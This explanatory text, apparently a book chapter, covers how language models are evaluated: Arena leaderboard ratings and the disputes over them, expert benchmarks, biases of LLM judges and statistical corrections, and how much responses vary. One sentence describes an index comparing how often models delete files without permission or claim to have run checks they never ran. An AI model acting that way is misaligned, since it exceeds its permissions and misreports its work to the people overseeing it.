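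The leading systems have very close scores. In a list from about September 2026 of the best text models at each price, Arena gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 1505, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 1500. Fable 5's six-point lead over Muse Spark 1.2 corresponds to winning 50.9% of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 1475, so Fable 5 should beat it about 54% of the time. Fable 5 cost $40 per million tokens (fragments of text), and GLM-5.3-Flash cost 21 cents. For many everyday requests, the difference in price probably matters more than the difference in rank.

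Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. Suppose three models' scores have confidence intervals of 1492 to 1508, 1487 to 1503, and 1475 to 1485. The first two intervals overlap, so either model could be first or second. The third interval lies below both, so that model is third. A model that a company announces as "number one" may have a range from first to fifth.

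Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that Arena uses only votes for one response or the other, so these votes are a forced choice. Arena found that these voters favoured the response on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

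The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which four ranking methods produced different rankings from the same votes.

### Private tests and fragile first places

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the leaderboard, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and then published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. In a simulation in the paper, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

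LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. The company put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure if all the versions are equally good. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high on average.

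The larger figure is plausible if the versions really differ. Much of the gain then comes from finding the version that Arena's voters like best, rather than from luck. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. But the version voters like best may not be best for other purposes, and users may never get it. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly available version separately.

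Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it means noise can move a model past four others in the ranking.

The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Companies can learn what Arena's visitors ask by entering their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They showed that training on such data could raise a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the leaderboard. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself. The experiment still shows that a model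 can learn to do well on this type of request, but Singh and colleagues found little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, compared with the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings the critics' estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

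Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they acknowledged. In response to their central complaint, Arena has since September 2025 marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after the model's release. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't meet the critics' demand that companies publish the results of every private test.

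First place in a ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched an older set of 57,477 votes for those with the most influence on the top rank, and found that removing two of them replaced one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with another in first place. In both votes, the model originally in second place had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model because it assigns them a very low probability.

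Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, so their finding doesn't mean that two typical votes could change the result. The two GPT-4 models are best treated as practically tied. The problem also occurs outside AI. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to swap the top two teams in an NBA ranking. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Better questions and judges may explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the scores are further apart.

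### Length, style and facts

Voters may also prefer a response for its appearance. LMSYS examined this in 2024 by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + γ × z

Here θ is the logarithm of a system's strength, z measures the difference in style between the two responses, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is based on the difference divided by the total, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. The program estimates γ along with the strengths, so winning simply by writing more no longer raises a system's estimated strength.

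According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), length had by far the largest effect of the four style features, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. Adjusting for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. But a longer response may win because it explains more, in which case the adjustment removes credit the system deserves. LMSYS acknowledged that it couldn't separate the two effects without an experiment. This matters less for the council tool's builder, because no summary can exceed 300 words.

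Checking the facts is a more direct way to find out whether votes reward bad responses. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Automated search agents had checked more than 2 million claims from real conversations and found that about 87% of those in ordinary text chats were true. The response with the more accurate claims wins the factual comparison, and these results count for 25% of the ranking by default.

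Arena found only a weak correlation between the models' accuracy scores and their popularity with voters. Giving accuracy more weight lowered the scores of most top models. This would be expected if users can't easily check what they read. Arena has since moved further away from relying on votes with its Alignment Index, which compares how often models do things like delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran (Arena, 2026).

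### Asking experts about real work

Arena's voters mostly judge responses to their own requests, whatever their expertise. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead asked professionals to judge work from their own occupations. Their OpenAI benchmark, *GDPval*, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts compared AI systems' work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

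Experts judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best system in October 2025, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did especially well on appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A win rate combines these qualities, although an accountant may care much more about accuracy. The experts may also have recognised some systems by their style, and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

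The experts also considered matters of taste, such as style and format, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. One expert's judgment of one piece of work is therefore weak evidence, but each system's result averages nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI system can complete an entire freelance project. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, animation and data analysis, and took professionals 28.9 hours on average. Evaluators compare the system's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts: it is not as good and "would not be accepted by a reasonable client", it is as good and a client would accept it, or it is better overall. The main score is the share of projects that receive either of the last two verdicts.

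Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics first, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. However, the best system in October 2025 passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on work that is closer to acceptable.

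The best results in October 2025 were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, but this gap doesn't show how much the wording of the question matters, because the tasks also differed. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer and involved more design, audio and video, which would lower the score under either question. GDPval also gave systems all the information they needed in a single request.

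A comparison like GDPval's helps a manager decide whether an AI system's draft is a good starting point for an expert who will check it. If nobody will correct the result, the manager needs to know how often a client would accept the work as delivered. For either purpose, comparing two AI systems directly is a more efficient way to choose between them. Mazeika and colleagues also did this. Their evaluators first judged which system came closer to completing the project, and compared overall quality only if both had succeeded.

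The council tool's builder could use the same order, asking residents and clerks first to mark each summary acceptable or unacceptable, and then to say which they preferred or that either would do. If version A won 56% of the comparisons with a winner but only 60% of its summaries were acceptable, the builder would know to keep working on A and not to release either version yet.

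## Using a language model as the judge

To mark 200 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable, the builder has to read each one alongside the minutes, then repeat the work for every new version. Many builders therefore use an LLM judge instead, as OpenAI did with HealthBench.

### Setting up a judge

The builder first writes a prompt that contains the material to judge, the criteria and the format for the answer. For the council tool, the prompt might include the minutes, a transcript of the recording, the summary and the three requirements. The builder could ask for a yes or no on each requirement, plus a quotation from the minutes for any error, so that a clerk can check the verdict quickly.

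The judge can score one response at a time or compare several. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried both methods with general-purpose models. They asked models to pick the best of four responses, and also to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. They reported whichever method worked better for each model, because nobody has settled which is best.

The builder can also give the judge a reference to help it detect when a summary omits something such as the drainage contract. A clerk's list of decisions does this and is less likely than a complete reference summary to make the judge penalise a different order or emphasis.

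Finally, the builder decides how many times to run the judge on each response. A language model normally chooses each word at random according to its probabilities, so the same summary can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, which makes the score repeatable, but the builder can't see how close the decision was. Averaging several runs at a higher temperature reduces the noise, and the spread of the scores shows how large it is. In comparisons, the builder should run each pair in both orders and record no winner if the verdict changes.

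### Position, length and family resemblance

Some of the judges in TradeoffBench seemed to show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Judging each pair of responses in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but a judge that changes its verdict on most pairs when the order is swapped provides little information about quality.

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer responses whatever they contain. The builder can test for it by padding a summary with two sentences that only repeat earlier points, which shouldn't raise the score. Agreement with human votes doesn't rule out this bias. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured longer responses, so a judge could match their votes partly by sharing the bias.

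Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses or those of a related model. Malik and colleagues measured it in reward models, which are language models that developers train to score the quality of responses, usually so that they can use the scores to train other systems. They had reward models built on different base models rank eight systems' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models from each family ranked that family's responses somewhat higher than the other reward models did. Because they all ranked the same responses, differences in quality can't explain the result.

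The effect doesn't always matter much. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to biology exam questions. Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. But the related judge, Gemma 4, scored it 11.5 points lower than Qwen 2.5, and the unrelated Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower. Both judges made nearly the same large mistake, so being related to Gemma 3 can explain little of it.

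### Single scores bunch near the top

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested judges that score one response at a time without a reference answer. They used 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judges rated every response ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The scores were also high, with judges such as Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 giving rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 on the ten-point scale. Because the judges used so little of the scale, the two responses in many pairs got the same score.

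| Judge, ten-point scale | Preferred response scored higher | Same score | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene-1 70B | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

The larger judges gave responses the same score more often than they ranked them in the wrong order. A finer scale helped only partly. When Llama 3 70B used a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, its ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1%, but its wrong rankings rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

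Girrbach and colleagues treat the ties as a weakness, which is fair if the judge has to choose the best of many responses. But "rejected" here means only that GPT-4 preferred the other response. Some of the rejected responses may have deserved an 8, and some of the ties may have been correct. The experiment can't separate these cases from failures to detect a real difference. Its judges are also fairly old open-weight models, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

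Their remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score. Instead of recording the number that the judge writes, the builder multiplies each possible number by its probability and adds up the results:

score = Σ n × p(n)

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and another summary the same scores with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The most likely score is 8 for both, but weighting each score by its probability gives 8.1 for the first and 7.9 for the second. Weighted scores raised average accuracy in choosing the preferred response by up to 5 percentage points. But they almost never tie, so a builder who always picks the higher score will find a winner even when two summaries are equally good.

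### Leaving equally good answers equal

Most tests of judges can't detect that mistake, because every item has one best response. RewardBench 2 is an exception because one of its six parts, Ties, has 102 handmade prompts with several equally correct answers. For instance, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and endless incorrect ones.

The score for this part depends on two conditions. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. In an invented example, judge A gives red 9, green 8 and brown 3, while judge B gives them 9, 5 and 4. Both judges meet the first condition because they score the two rainbow colours, red and green, above brown. Judge A also meets the second, since its correct answers are 1 point apart and the lower one is 5 points above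 brown. Judge B fails it because its correct answers are 4 points apart and green is only 1 point above brown. A system trained with judge B's scores would learn to say "red" more strongly than it learned to avoid wrong answers.

| Judge or reward model | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
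| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The reward model with the best average was more than 9 points behind the leader on Ties, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee the ability that Ties tests. Training data seems to matter a great deal. A reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on Ties when they trained it on one collection of preferences, 56.0 when they trained it on another, and 87.6 when they used both.

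These scores are from 2025, and later work has often not addressed the question. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of judges, dropped the Ties part because it didn't fit the study's testing method. Girrbach and colleagues also excluded ties from their benchmarks. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence for the council tool, since it is much easier to see that red and green are equally correct than that two different summaries are equally useful.

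For a more relevant test, the builder can collect pairs of summaries for which most residents said either would do, then count how often the judge names a winner in both orders. A judge that often does so has probably applied a preference that nobody declared, as the judges in TradeoffBench did when criteria conflicted. The answer format has to at least allow ties, and a builder that uses weighted scores can record a tie when the difference is below a set minimum. The test also needs pairs with a clear winner, because a judge that always answered "tie" would pass on the first set of pairs.

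### Does the judge agree with people as well as a person does?

An 80% match between a judge and the majority of human raters is hard to interpret, because individual people don't always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with a person directly. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

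In an invented example, three clerks and a judge rate 100 summaries. For each summary, the evaluator checks whether clerk 1 or the judge agrees better with the other two clerks. Clerk 1 does better on 15 summaries, the judge does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Clerk 1 therefore leads by 5 percentage points.

The test lets the judge be slightly worse than a clerk because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points for a comparison with experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the clerk's lead is reliably below the allowance. Clerk 1 leads by 5 points, with a standard error of 5 points. That lead is three standard errors below an allowance of 20, so the judge wins. With an allowance of 10, it would be only one standard error below, and the judge would not win. The evaluator repeats this for the other clerks,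 corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the clerks.

A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than a person, so readers need to know how much worse the test allows it to be. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed with at least one type of prompt. Within SummEval, a dataset of summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. Builders should test a judge on each criterion separately, since one that can assess clarity may still be poor at noticing omissions.

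The test works well for narrow questions. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked AI models about more than 60,000 things that don't exist, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each response declined to answer. Four people, one of them an author, labelled 120 responses, and the judge won against all four in the test. This is good evidence that the model can judge that yes-or-no question, but we can infer little from it about how well the same model would judge a summary.

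*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to datasets in which different people rate different items. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha) is reliably less than 10%. In SummEval, the human ratings had an alpha of 0.60, so alpha had to stay above 0.56. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings raised it to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54.

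The judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the default prompt, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the results. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

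Both tests depend on the human raters. Omar and colleagues found that even a judge that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. If most of the raters are drivers, a judge that ignores what bus passengers need can also pass. Testing the judge separately against each group would reveal this, but every item would then need at least three ratings from each group. Neither test can detect a mistake that the raters and the judge share, or remove the distortion caused by forcing a rater to choose between two options they find reasonable.

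Passing either test only supports using the judge in place of one person, but builders usually want to replace the whole panel. Running one judge three times is no substitute for three people, because all three runs can repeat the same mistake.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a judge that passes can give the wrong percentage. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of the summaries that people accept and 30% of those that people reject. It accepts 84% of the summaries by version A of the council tool and 72% of those by version B.

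If the true share of acceptable summaries is θ, the judge will accept

p = 0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6 × θ

so the true share is

θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6

This gives 0.54 / 0.6 = 90% for version A and 0.42 / 0.6 = 70% for version B. The real gap is 20 points, compared with 12 in the judge's scores.

| Per 100 summaries | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to people | 90 | 70 |
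| Acceptable, and the judge accepts | 81 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, but the judge accepts | 3 | 9 |
| **Judge's total** | **84** | **72** |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with the same error rates. It makes systems look too good when fewer than 75% of their responses are acceptable and too bad when more than 75% are. If only 20% were acceptable, it would report 42%. The correction itself dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen devised it for medical screening tests. In general, with s for the share of good responses that the judge accepts and f for the share of bad ones,

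θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

The builder has to estimate s and f from responses that both people and the judge have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. If people labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad responses, and the judge alone marked n others, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 summaries marked by the judge and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval is about 90% ± 10 for version A and 70% ± 9 for version B. An interval based only on the judge's 1,000 marks would be 84% ± 2 for version A, which is far too narrow and doesn't contain the true value. The estimate of the gap between the versions, roughly 20 ± 7 points, is more precise than the estimate for either version because an error in s or f shifts both estimates in a similar way.

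But if people had labelled 200 randomly chosen summaries by version A and the builder had ignored the judge, the interval would have been about ± 4 points, so the judge makes the estimate worse in this example. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven judges on Chatbot Arena data. Using the human labels alone would have given a lower variance every time, although the strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close to matching it. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad responses has to be right at least 85% of the time to help, even when half of the responses are acceptable. GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to help on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

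Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the people's own result and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

θ = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on all the other responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose people accept 88% of 200 randomly chosen summaries, while the judge accepts 82% of the same summaries and 84% of 1,000 others. The labelled summaries were apparently a little worse than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate adds the full 2-point difference to the people's 88%, giving 90%. A refined version, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the variance. Here λ is about a third, and the estimate is 88.7%. The interval shrinks from about ± 4.2 points to ± 3.7, as it would if people labelled another 50 summaries. If the judge is useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to 88%.

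Rogan and Gladen's correction works even if the share of good responses differs between the labelled set and the new one, as long as s and f stay the same. Prediction-powered inference requires labelled responses that are representative of the ones being evaluated, so a new version of the tool needs new labels.

A new version can change the judge's error rates, so reusing old ones saves that work but can bias the comparison. If version A writes so fluently that the judge accepts 60% of its bad summaries instead of 30%, its 84% acceptance rate corresponds to a true share of good summaries of 0.24 / 0.3 = 80%, and its lead over version B is only 10 points.

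On Fiedler's biology questions, Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when judging Gemma 3 (s − f = 0.09) than when judging Qwen 2.5 (s − f = 0.38). Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each system with its uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the values are low or differ widely. Similar values don't guarantee that the shared correction will help. On mathematics questions, the difference in s − f could have been due to chance, but the correction still moved the estimate further from the truth.

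### When people have to stay involved

The main argument for judges is scale. Jung and Gonen needed people to label only 120 responses and used a model for the responses about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. A judge can also regrade a year of council summaries whenever the rubric changes, which would take clerks weeks. If the builder keeps the model version, prompt and settings fixed, the judge applies nearly the same standard every time, whereas a human rater may become stricter or more tired. This consistency is lost if the company behind the judge replaces the model, so the builder should then repeat the validation and regrade the older versions.

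The most serious argument against judges is that they may share mistakes with the systems they judge. Suppose the transcript of a council meeting turns "fifteen" into "fifty". A summarization tool repeats the error, and the judge accepts it because it matches the transcript. More runs or a second judge that reads the same transcript won't catch the error, but someone who listens to the recording can. In Fiedler's experiment, judges from two different companies were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

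People therefore have to write the standard, label a fresh random sample for each new version, and decide what to do when residents want different things. They also have to check individual summaries when a mistake could do serious harm, because a corrected average doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. Of every 100 summaries by version A, the judge rejects 16, of which 9 are acceptable. A clerk can recover those 9 by reading the 16 rejected summaries. But 3 of the 84 accepted summaries are unacceptable, and the clerk can find them only by reading accepted summaries too. For routine meetings, reading a random sample of the accepted summaries may be enough, but for an eviction hearing, somebody should read the summary before residents do.

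## Measuring how much responses vary

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the council tool can produce an acceptable summary of a meeting on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. An evaluator who collects one summary per meeting can estimate how often the tool succeeds, but can't tell whether it would succeed again on the same meeting.

In an invented example, versions A and B of the tool each produce an acceptable summary 90% of the time. Version A always fails on the same tenth of meetings, perhaps those with poor sound, and succeeds on the rest. Version B fails in a tenth of its attempts to summarize any given meeting.

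| Share of meetings | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptable on all five runs | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| Acceptable on at least one of five runs | 90% | 99.999% |
| Two runs give different results | 0% | 18% |

The builder can work around version A's failures by sending meetings with poor sound to a clerk. Version B's failures follow no pattern, so someone has to check every summary. If someone does check, version B is the better tool, because a second try usually works, while version A fails every time on the same meetings.

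Pass^k is the chance that all of k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Suppose 8 of 10 summaries of one meeting are acceptable. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten, 56 include only acceptable summaries, so the estimate of pass^5 for that meeting is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33%. This shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of ten runs raises the fifth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

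Real systems differ in this way too. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was 18%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58%, but second on solving a task 20 times in a row, at 47%. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, its chance of solving a task 20 times in a row would have been 0.58²⁰, or about 0.002%. Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, like those of version A.

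If the builder can grade only 500 summaries, repeating runs means testing fewer meetings. With one summary from each of 500 meetings, the standard error of the acceptance rate is 1.3 percentage points for both versions. With five summaries from each of 100 meetings, it stays at 1.3 points for version B but rises to 3 points for version A, because the repeats add no information about version A's average. Testing more meetings is therefore better for estimating the average, and repeats are needed only to measure consistency. A reasonable compromise is to run most meetings once and a random subset several times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI agents too often use a single run and too rarely report how many runs they used.

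### Which variation is wanted

Three summaries of the same meeting can open with different items and all be acceptable. But if one gives the rezoning vote as 5–4 and another as 6–3, the builder can tell that at least one is wrong without looking at the minutes. Comparing repeated responses is an easy way to find some factual errors, but it misses errors that occur every time, such as a wrong number copied from the transcript.

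Variation can also do harm when a resident acts on the response. If the tool tells one resident that she must register before speaking at a hearing and tells her neighbour that he can just turn up, one of them has been misinformed and may lose the chance to speak. Variation can cause trouble even when both options are good. If the tool recommends the planning committee when a resident asks on Monday and the budget hearing when she asks on Tuesday, she can't tell whether something has changed or the tool has just picked differently, and she may trust it less. The tool could avoid this by naming both meetings every time and explaining who might prefer which.

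Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that uniform responses are a problem for some tasks and desirable for others. They sort tasks into eight categories, six of which are shown here.

| Kind of task | Example | What can usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
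| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| A problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
| Information about history and society | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements, such as theme and tone |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint |

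The last category suits gift ideas better than advice about hearings. The question of whether a resident must register has one correct answer, even if she would call the response advice. The categories therefore apply more naturally to parts of a response than to a whole conversation.

Trying to make responses more varied without considering the task can cause errors. When Jain and colleagues used a higher temperature or simply asked for different answers, models gave about two different answers in five tries to questions with only one correct answer. The three commercial models avoided this when the instructions specified what should vary, and they produced two or three different methods for solving mathematics problems.

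Automatic measures of variety can also miss the differences that matter to people. Eleven people judged whether 105 pairs of responses were meaningfully different. The majority's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with a measure of differences in vocabulary and 0.78 with a measure of differences in meaning. LLM judges did better, at 0.90 to 0.94, when given the definition of a meaningful difference for the relevant category. But their advantage came mostly from tasks such as factual questions. On creative writing, their correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the measure of meaning. Each category had only 15 pairs.

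### One model's repeated answers, and other models' answers

The best-known study of uniform responses is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). The researchers started with 37,426 short English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. They used GPT-4o to pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers, such as a request for a joke about electric vehicles, and named this collection Infinity-Chat. They also had three people check each of 100 requests, and the majority judged 89 of them to be open-ended.

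They then had each model answer 100 requests 50 times and measured how similar the answers were. For this they used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a list of numbers, much as BERTScore does with words. The similarity of lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

In a made-up example with lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity over all 1,225 pairs of the model's fifty answers. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request.

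Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 71% to 82% depending on the pair of models. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

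Changing how the models chose their words made their responses only a little more varied. With min-p sampling and a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Responses were nearly as similar for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers (0.80) as for the other requests (0.84).

### Judging answers on which tastes differ

Models might give uniform answers partly because they are trained with scores that favour one good answer over another. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether automatic scores match people's ratings of alternative answers. They collected 18,750 ratings of single responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 12,500 comparisons of two responses, with 25 people judging each item. They compared these judgments with the scores of four LLM judges and six reward models, and with the probabilities that 56 language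 models assigned to the responses.

All three kinds of score matched people's judgments less well when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. This suggests that an LLM judge is less dependable when people's tastes differ.

Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge. The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.1 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.3 if they have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the average is a noisier target when raters disagree more. Among responses of nearly equal quality, much of the difference in average ratings may also be noise. Comparing the judge with individual raters, as the alternative annotator test does, would be fairer.

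### What a similarity of 0.8 means

*Artificial Hivemind* reports that randomly paired responses, usually to different requests, had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. It offers this range only as a reference point for the scale, since two answers to the same request will naturally be more alike.

For a better comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's figure of 61% is still two to three times as high, so the models did repeat ideas. But a score above 0.8 doesn't prove that two responses share an idea.

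Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all newer than those in the original study, for metaphors about 12 topics. Repeated responses from a single model had an average similarity of 0.805, much as before. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their responses about it, though time was one of the least varied topics. The original study had described two groups of metaphors, with time as a river and time as a weaver. When Claude Fable 5 labelled responses from 43 of that study's models, it found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The description of two groups was wrong, and the responses were even more concentrated on a single idea than it implied.

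Neither study shows whether people's responses would vary more. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

Counting ideas is easier to interpret than averaging similarities. If pᵢ is the share of responses that express idea i, the effective number of ideas is

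N = exp(−Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Two equally common ideas give 2. Three ideas with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give only 1.9, because one of them dominates. Very different distributions can therefore give almost the same number, so an evaluator should also report the share of the most common idea. A person or a language model still has to decide which responses express the same idea.

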